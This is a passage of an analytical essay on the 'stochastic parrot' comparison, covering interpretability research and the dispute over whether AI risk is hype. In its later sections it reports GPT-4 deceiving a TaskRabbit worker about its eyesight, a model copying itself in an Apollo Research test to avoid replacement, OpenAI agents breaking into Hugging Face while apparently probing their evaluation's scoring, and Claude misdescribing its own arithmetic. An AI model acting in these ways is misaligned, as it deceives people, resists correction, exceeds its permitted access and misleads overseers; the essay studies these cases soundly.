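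They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

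Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations in 1,000 positions until the probe's reading changed for one square. If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should then follow the rules for the altered position. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average after the edit fell to 0.06. The training games included no such boards, so the network had no examples of what to play there.

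Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probe had done so badly. Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This is convenient because the rules are the same for both players. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" read 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for one based on black and white. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe can't make that switch because it can only weight and add its inputs. Once Nanda and colleagues knew this, they could edit the model's internal board simply by adding a list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This worked as well as the earlier method and could also erase a disc.

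Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it uses shortcuts as the board fills up, because most of the remaining empty squares are then legal moves. Edits to the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

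The result extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and report that all learned the layout of the board. Depth seems to affect whether a network uses that layout. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that deeper networks use it in their middle layers, while shallow ones don't use it when they choose a move.

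Bender and colleagues had ruled out a model of the world in language models because training never includes a listener. Othello-GPT was also trained without a listener, yet it built a model of the board and used it. This shows that such training can produce a model of a world, but we can't infer from it what any particular chatbot has learned. Othello-GPT's world has 64 squares and exact rules, and it had 20 million games to learn them from.

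Othello-GPT also does not refute Bender and Koller's account of meaning. Nothing connects its token for C4 to a square on a real board, and it has no communicative intent. Since the moves determine the board, a defender of their octopus argument can correctly add that the board is only a pattern in the lists of moves. But if a network can recover a situation from text because the text depends on that situation, then the claim that "it only learns patterns in text" rules out much less than it seems to.

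### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined the inner workings of the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They used the substitute to trace which features led to an answer, then tested the explanation by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original model.

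When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses both a direct association between the two cities and a two-step route. In the two-step route, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

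Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and deal with the rhyme only at the last word. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between, helping to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit".

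In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The edit changed the ending of one line about moonlight from "the peaceful night" to "the meadow's verdant green". In the poem about the carrot, this sort of edit had an effect only at the line break.

The model still generates one token at a time, so "autocomplete" still describes the mechanism accurately. But "haphazardly stitching together" poorly describes a line whose early words depend on a word that comes later. The experiment is not evidence for or against communicative intent, since a model can plan a rhyme without having anything to tell the reader.

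Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they mostly report the successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their study shows that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

### How a model adds

The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another handles only the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

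When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached its answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Nothing in the traced calculation matches that account. They point out that a model learns to give explanations by simulating the ones in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. The parrot comparison therefore fits the model's explanation better than its addition.

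The table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model used the entry to predict the volume's year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. A stored copy of the line "36 + 59 = 95" would not have helped, because the reference doesn't contain that sum. When the researchers swapped in the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

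*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a less tidy process. The study examined four open models, mainly a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answering problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step. In the later layers, about 200 neurons (the network's basic units) per layer did most of the calculation. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Other rules depend on such things as whether the first number is even. No single rule picks out 158, but the model reaches it through the combined effect of many rules.

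Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into recognisable types of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, the model's accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still made the right number more likely. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant rules were present, but their combined effect was too weak to produce the right answer.

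Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise their answers nor use a robust algorithm. Plain memorisation is unlikely because there are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers without the total going above 1,000, and roughly 3,200 neurons do most of the computation for all of them.

These findings partly support Chiang, who wrote that GPT-3 had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. A collection of overlapping rules that sometimes fails is an approximation, not the small calculator he imagined in an ideal compressed file. But each rule covers thousands of sums, so the collection isn't a blurred copy of sums on the web either. The findings may depend on how a model reads numbers. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that people use to carry. The experiments also test answers given in one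 step, without written working.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that gives good directions also has an accurate map. They turned each taxi journey in Manhattan into a list of tokens giving the starting point, the destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained some networks on the shortest routes between two points and others on random walks through the streets.

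The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tried a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns must be possible after both. On a scale where a correct map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the second network's journeys had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map reconstructed from real journeys, with random mistakes added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

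The bad maps caused trouble when journeys included detours. Replacing one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes. The network trained on random walks did far better, completing 74% of its journeys even when three quarters of the turns were random.

Vafa and colleagues found the same split in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed their tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly. They also tested chatbots on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues leave the same seating arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after either set, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on a test of this.

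These results support a cautious version of the parrots paper's claim, that a network can produce nearly faultless output without a coherent model of what the output describes.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map inside it. They could read almost every intersection reliably from its activations. They also edited the network's representation of the taxi's position, moving the taxi to a different intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the turn that leads from the new position to the destination in 93% of 200 trials, and never chose it without the edit. Another test showed that the network represents which intersection comes next along most of the streets, and a separate part of its activations represents the direction of the destination.

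Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's mistakes to losing track of the taxi's position. The network packs more than 4,500 intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens. Training almost never included this situation. The signal for a different intersection can then dominate, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the stricter test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so the repair was far from complete.

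The network therefore had a much better map than the misleading one that Vafa and colleagues drew from its journeys. Their conclusion still holds for the networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of the intersections from these networks, which almost never recovered from deliberately awkward detours.

In both the Manhattan and Othello experiments, models trained on random data formed better world models than those trained on the choices of good drivers and expert players. This is probably because good routes and moves leave out most of what is possible, while random ones eventually cover it all. Human writing doesn't closely resemble either kind of data. It has a purpose, but it also includes mistakes, arguments and accounts of things going wrong, so we can't infer from these experiments how coherent a chatbot's picture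 of the world is.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets learns why they move as they do. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

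F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of this force and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, they got a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

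Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other pair, and the network never learned their order well enough to measure distances accurately.

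Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors to them during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. When the network received 100 earlier positions, probes found the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler had likewise described orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century without knowing what force was responsible. The network represented the force itself less precisely, and probes found an accurate representation only when the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, which are enough to work out where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The researchers used probes without interventions, so they showed that the networks contain this information but not that the networks use it.

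The network that fitted ellipses also predicted planets' future positions in their orbits more accurately than the one that represented forces. This complicates Chiang's argument, taken from Hutter, that the best compression requires understanding. The ellipse-fitting network still had a world model, since planets do move in ellipses, but that model would be little use for calculating the path of a rocket with its engine on.

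Language models have an advantage over these networks because their training data includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to predict the other 440 values, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The masses are constant within a solar system, so the missing values depended only on the planet's distance from the sun, and someone who thought of Newton's law could have worked them out. The results suggest that a model can be trained on many statements of a law and still fail to use it when the question doesn't name it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and its results may not hold for newer models.

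## From mimicry to the claim that AI risk is hype

In the spring of 2023, the parrots paper became part of a public quarrel over whether AI could endanger humanity. People who feared advanced AI cited the paper as evidence of danger. Its authors replied that such fear was a kind of hype, and two of them were still arguing this in 2026.

### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The institute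 also asked for new regulators, watermarks for generated content, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

Most of these requests would make sense even if nobody expected a catastrophe. But the letter also contains a series of questions. The first is whether machines should flood the world with "propaganda and untruth". Later ones are much broader, such as whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

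By May 5, the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. Gary Marcus signed too, although his examples of prompts that language models failed on had supplied much of the early evidence for calling them fancy autocomplete. He evidently thought it consistent to believe that the models understood little and to want to stop the training of bigger ones.

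The letter opens by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works in alphabetical order, starting with the parrots paper and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The parrots paper denied language models any understanding, but another footnote cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Microsoft researchers took the opposite view of the models' prospects and saw early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4.

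### The authors' answer

Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), she also objected to "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the institute) and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". According to Reuters' corrected article, the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Bender wrote on Twitter that she was glad to see the question about propaganda but found the ones after it "unhinged".

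On March 31, the paper's four listed authors published a joint statement. They accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and warned against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artefacts but with their builders".

Neither objection depends on what a language model understands. A company would be just as accountable for a machine that understood everything, and a distraction can be harmful whether or not the distant danger is real.

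The paper's view of language models matters more to whether the institute should have cited it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone means claiming only that they endorse the sentence where they are cited, not the whole letter. By that standard, the citation was a mistake, because that sentence in the letter is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and Bender and colleagues had argued that language models only appear to understand. The paper would have been a good source for a sentence saying only that language models can do serious harm.

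Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the institute also cited, agreed with some of the letter but disliked how it used her research. She had argued that current AI could already influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. A forged video of a missile launch, for example, could increase the risk of nuclear war by fooling the right people for only a few minutes. Her position conflicts with the view that an AI catastrophe requires a machine with a mind.

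The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said it knew of no natural law that would prevent AI from matching the best humans at almost any task, and that it was assuming this would happen sooner than many expected. It conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". It also replied that concerns about present harms and future risks were "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, among other measures.

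The absence of a natural law against such AI shows only that it is possible, not that it is close. But the institute mainly worried about systems that didn't exist yet, and even a perfectly accurate description of GPT-4 couldn't establish what later models could do.

### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it contained no specific policy proposal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had tweeted six months earlier that he was a stochastic parrot.

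The press release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that while people deal with immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use, industry and governments also need to confront the risk that future AI could threaten human existence. Critics wondered why executives would warn that their technology might kill everyone and then keep building it. One answer was that the warnings helped to sell it. In *Media*, Bender lists an August 2023 interview that the Dutch newspaper *NRC* published under a headline calling apocalyptic visions of AI "marketing". The same month, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote an article for *Scientific American* titled "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

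### *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna developed their case against the industry in *The AI Con* (2025), a book billed in its subtitle as a guide to fighting big technology companies' hype. "Con" means a confidence trick. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article that draws on the book, Bender describes how she thinks the trick works.

The argument that AI risk is hype starts with the octopus argument's point that people imagine a mind behind fluent text. Since a language model can imitate writing on almost any subject, companies can market it as nearly ready for almost any job. They also use the term "AI" for unrelated technologies, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and the chatbot's apparent intelligence makes those look more impressive. Bender adds that AI researchers allow this by not insisting on rigorous tests. She cites a study that found that most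 work on AI, including proposals to regulate it, assumes the systems do what their makers claim.

Bender considers the trick very profitable. She cites estimates that worldwide investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024 and that AI companies received 64% of the money invested in American start-ups in the first half of 2025.

Her complaint about the word "AI" is reasonable, and a buyer should ask which system a salesperson means. But she also says that protein prediction, chess, translation and answering questions all come from separate, purpose-built systems. She is wrong about the last two, since the same chatbot can translate a letter, answer questions about it and write computer programs. A company can truthfully advertise this range, though it may well exaggerate how reliably the chatbot does each job.

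In 2026 Bender repeated her claims about marketing and distraction. The Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Bender is an associate of the lab, which is at the University of Washington. She said that algorithms becoming conscious and deciding to kill everyone "is not the problem I'm worried about". She was more concerned about privacy, the environmental effects of data centres and what chatbots do to people's mental health. According to the lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that spring that the companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", and she believes they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

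Gebru was blunter that November in an interview with the journalist Gil Durán, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She recalled telling reporters, "Magical machine gods don't exist." She also said that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change, he replied that climate change wouldn't kill every single human being but AI could. Gebru thinks such talk carries a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

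Gebru connected the warnings to OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share listings and to the defence contracts they wanted. A moment later she said that the companies were also using the warnings as an excuse not to list. These claims don't contradict each other, because companies can use the same words for different ends. But if planning to sell shares and delaying the sale both count as evidence that the warnings are insincere, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against that claim.

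### The argument in four steps

Many people who say that AI risk is hype have an argument like this in mind:

1. A language model only imitates text that people have written.
2. Something that only imitates has no aims of its own, so it can't act dangerously.
3. Talk of a catastrophe caused by AI is therefore mistaken.
4. People who keep talking about one either misunderstand the technology or profit from the fear.

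The argument starts with a claim about how language models work and ends with a claim about their risks and an accusation of hype. Bender and Gebru don't set it out this way, and much of what they say about risk doesn't depend on it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a fuller version. Its author calls chatbots "improv machines" that produce statistically likely words, finds no evidence that they have desires or a will to survive, and concludes that the frightening stories about them are "marketing copy".

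One of those stories is about GPT-4. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the pause letter, has told it on television and in the *New York Times*. In his version, GPT-4 couldn't solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a human worker through TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

The transcripts are less dramatic. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire somebody and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also handled its exchange with the worker and reminded it what to do when it lost track. The model did come up with the excuse about eyesight, but the essayist points out that the web is full of complaints about these puzzles from people who can't see well. Poor eyesight would therefore be a likely reason for Mary Brown to be unable to solve one.

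This correction is fair, and it is wrong to tell the story as a case of a machine scheming on its own. But knowing where the lie came from doesn't make it harmless, since the worker believed it and solved the puzzle. The Future of Life Institute had described the episode more carefully in its answers of March 2023, where it said only that someone could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a worker. That capability is enough for someone who wants to run a fraud.

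### Two arguments that don't need a parrot

The argument that companies profit from talk of powerful AI is separate from the argument that language models are mimics, and it would hold even if the models understood language. The *Quanta* essayist notes that developers voluntarily publish accounts of their models' alarming behaviour, which she calls "the best advertising money can't buy". A buyer may well take a model's ability to deceive people as evidence that it can handle routine work such as bookkeeping.

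This incentive gives people a reason to check what companies say about their own products, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. It also applies to some of the people who issue warnings much more than others. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did academics who study pandemics and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders, who had AI of their own to promote, had not signed when the center announced the statement. The pause letter would have been a strange way to promote OpenAI, since it asked the company to stop work on its next model. Some people therefore accused Musk of trying to hold back a competitor. Tegmark called the accusation "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

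The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms is about how much attention the public and politicians have to give, so it doesn't depend on the parrot comparison either. If their attention is fixed, time spent debating extinction leaves less for discrimination or working conditions. But a frightening story might also make people more willing to regulate AI in general. The institute's reply that the two concerns aren't mutually exclusive is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an organisation can support both causes while newspapers cover only the more exciting one. Dori-Hacohen made this complaint to Reuters, saying that some serious risks don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

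Critics can therefore give up the comparison with parrots and keep both of these arguments. But they can't use either one to show that a catastrophe won't happen. For that they need something like the argument from imitation.

### Danger without desires

The argument's first premise, that language models only imitate text, is doubtful. A model that plans a rhyme before it writes the line, or that learned from automatic checks of its answers, does more than imitate. Even if the premise is true, the argument also needs the premise that a mere imitator can't act dangerously. The parrots paper by Bender and colleagues gives good reasons to reject this second premise, since many of the dangers it describes come from fluent text with no understanding behind it.

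People often do the damage in those cases, by believing the text or misusing it, but that doesn't make the dangers different in kind, because the same is true of many catastrophes. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute mentions a program for designing medicines that researchers showed in 2022 could be used to design new biochemical weapons. The danger depended on how well the program worked and who was using it, and required no intent on the program's part.

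The usual disagreement is over machines that cause harm no one intended. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers told it they were going to replace it. He took this as a sign that it really didn't want them to shut it down. The *Quanta* essayist found transcripts of a test like this from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The researchers had instructed the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that "nothing else matters". They then showed it a company email that said its replacement would have other goals and explained how the model might copy itself.

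Hinton told the essayist that a sufficiently intelligent system will work out that it has to survive to do what people have asked, even without a survival instinct, if it can set itself smaller goals on the way to a larger one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (no relation to Margaret Mitchell of the parrots paper), thinks this gets intelligence wrong, because a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't first try to seize the world's resources so that nobody can interfere.

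Mitchell's example shows that intelligence doesn't have to lead to a grab for power. But the person fetching the coffee will still look both ways before crossing the road, which is all Hinton's argument strictly requires. People don't go to extremes for coffee because they also have other aims and a sense of what is acceptable. Testing can show whether a particular model has similar restraints. The Apollo test is of limited use here because the researchers had told the model to put its goal above everything else, but it does show how a model might behave if a careless user gave it the same instruction.

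The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo offered the essayist a deeper reason to doubt that chatbots care about surviving. In his view, only something that constantly has to maintain itself can care about anything. A living cell falls apart unless it takes in food and keeps its membrane intact, so things can be good or bad for it. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them but overheats if it does. It might respond to a request by asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow. It would make a poor product because it would care more about existing than about finishing anyone's work.

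Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a system doesn't have to care about survival to be hard to stop. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine because its code makes it, not because it wants to live, and it can still shut down a hospital's computers. If a language model copied itself because that was a likely continuation of the story in its instructions, the people trying to remove it would face the same problem as if it had done so out of fear.

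The *Quanta* essay comes close to accepting this. It concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and trick or destroy people, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That exception is large, because people use these systems by giving them instructions. Mitchell, who worries more about false information and misplaced trust, adds that a system with access to someone's bank account could have "catastrophic effects" even if it was only playing a role.

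### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company where Margaret Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

These agents ran on ordinary token prediction, but the break-in was real however one describes their inner workings. So the premise that imitators can't act dangerously is false, unless these agents weren't imitators, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them.

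The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read account of the affair, in which "secret AI civilizations" rose, fell and came back at OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with Seth and compared the account to good food blended with dog excrement. Neither critic denied that something serious had happened. Seth wrote that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things", which he thought showed a need for much better evaluation and sandboxing (barriers that seal a program off from outside systems).

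On another reading, OpenAI is responsible for the event because it ran the agents and failed to contain them, and a story about rebellious machines excuses the people at fault. California made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Bender and her co-authors on the parrots paper had this in mind when they wrote in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders. In her encyclopedia article, Bender explains how builders escape it, using four factors identified by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. So many people work on a computer system that none of them seems responsible. Companies deny liability in their software licences, everyone treats bugs as normal, and people blame the computer because it was the immediate cause. Saying "the agents did it" would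 be a good example of the last factor.

The charge of negligence may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is hype, because a company can only be negligent with something that can do damage. If language models were as harmless as a phone's autocomplete, it wouldn't have mattered how well OpenAI had isolated them. People who blame the company and people who fear the technology can agree on what happened in July, and both have reason to ask for stricter controls.

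The break-in is much weaker evidence for the extinction statement. Getting into one company's systems is far less serious than endangering humanity, so a sceptic can accept everything in METR's report and still think talk of extinction is absurd. But the sceptic then has to claim that neither present models nor their successors will be competent enough to do damage on that scale. That claim needs evidence about what the models can do, updated as they change, and calling them parrots doesn't provide it.

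### Whether the comparisons changed minds

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has spread. Bender's list of press appearances includes an Italian interview from March 2023 headlined ChatGPT is "just a parrot", a French one from 2024 headlined "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding", and a Swiss radio item from 2025 that calls AI a stochastic parrot with no ability to reason. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes her 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of the *Sparks* paper. The pause letter had cited both of their papers in 2023. In October 2026, the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) published a close reading of the parrot passage to make sense of what he called an "increasingly contested analogy".

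The argument that AI companies use fear as marketing has also spread. In 2024 *New Scientist* ran an article headlined "OpenAI's warnings about risky AI are mostly just marketing", and in April 2026 the BBC published "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Both are on Bender's list, which includes only articles that quote or mention her and is therefore a poor guide to press coverage in general.

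Headlines show that people came across the comparison, but not that it persuaded them. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may pick up "stochastic parrot" because it expresses what they think. In that case, the belief would explain the phrase's spread rather than result from it. Bender, Costello and colleagues treat metaphor as a way to shape public debate, but their article is an interview. It records how Bender, who has watched the phrase closely for years, thinks it has worked, and doesn't measure its effect on other people.

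Most Americans were worried about AI by the spring of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's press release cites a poll in which 61% of them said that AI threatens humanity's future. The parrots paper was two years old by then and had been widely publicized. The figure might have been higher without the paper, but a single poll can't show that.

It isn't obvious whether the comparison should make people more or less worried about AI. Somebody who hears that a chatbot is a parrot may stop worrying that it will take over the world and start worrying that it will give a relative bad medical advice. Bender would regard that as progress. A survey that measured only overall worry about AI might show no change, because the two effects would cancel out.

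To measure the effect, researchers would have to give similar groups the same facts about a chatbot, call it a parrot or an autocomplete for some groups and an assistant for others, and then ask separate questions about trust, everyday harms and catastrophe. They would also have to ask again some weeks later, since a metaphor that changes people's answers on a questionnaire may not change their views for long. Counting headlines and citations doesn't measure this effect.

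By September 2026, some of the public argument had moved away from the claim that AI risk is hype. That month *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). Its subheading cites a "recent spate of reports about the technology's destructive power" and draws two lessons from them: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

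## Reasoning models and the charge of imitation

The argument that AI risk is hype assumes that a language model only imitates text people have written. That assumption was easier to defend when pretraining made up nearly all of a model's training. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone has written a similar solution. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

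### Sixteen attempts at a question

The usual example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes an experimental version called R1-Zero. To make it, DeepSeek took a base model, which had been through pretraining but none of the later stages, and trained it on questions in mathematics, programming and logic without showing it any worked solutions.

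The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program checked mathematics attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming attempts by running the code on test cases. An attempt also earned credit for putting its working and its answer between the right markers, but the content of the working did not affect the reward.

The training software then scores each attempt against the others on the same question:

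score = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose a correct attempt gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and the tokens in those with negative scores less probable. If only one attempt is correct, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

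The method is crude, since a pointless remark in a successful attempt gets the same boost as the step that solved the problem. Useful habits stand out only over a great many attempts, and R1-Zero made more than five million.

During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of its 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its working also grew longer, and it went back over its steps more often. One intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through solving an equation.

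R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within its working. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the working easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also trained R1 on examples of readable working and on preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest.

DeepSeek then trained smaller models to predict the larger model's worked solutions token by token, a procedure called distillation. This is imitation in the plainest sense, and it passed on skills that the larger model had learned by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled models outperformed the ordinary instruction-trained versions of the same small models.

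### What the two sides dispute

Some researchers say that a model trained this way is trained to be right, so "likely text" no longer describes what the training selects for.

Others reply that the model still draws tokens by probability, and that training can only reinforce successes the model could already reach by chance. On this view, reinforcement learning concentrates probability on good solutions that pretraining had made possible. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this view some support, reporting that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which lets the base model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to choose from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

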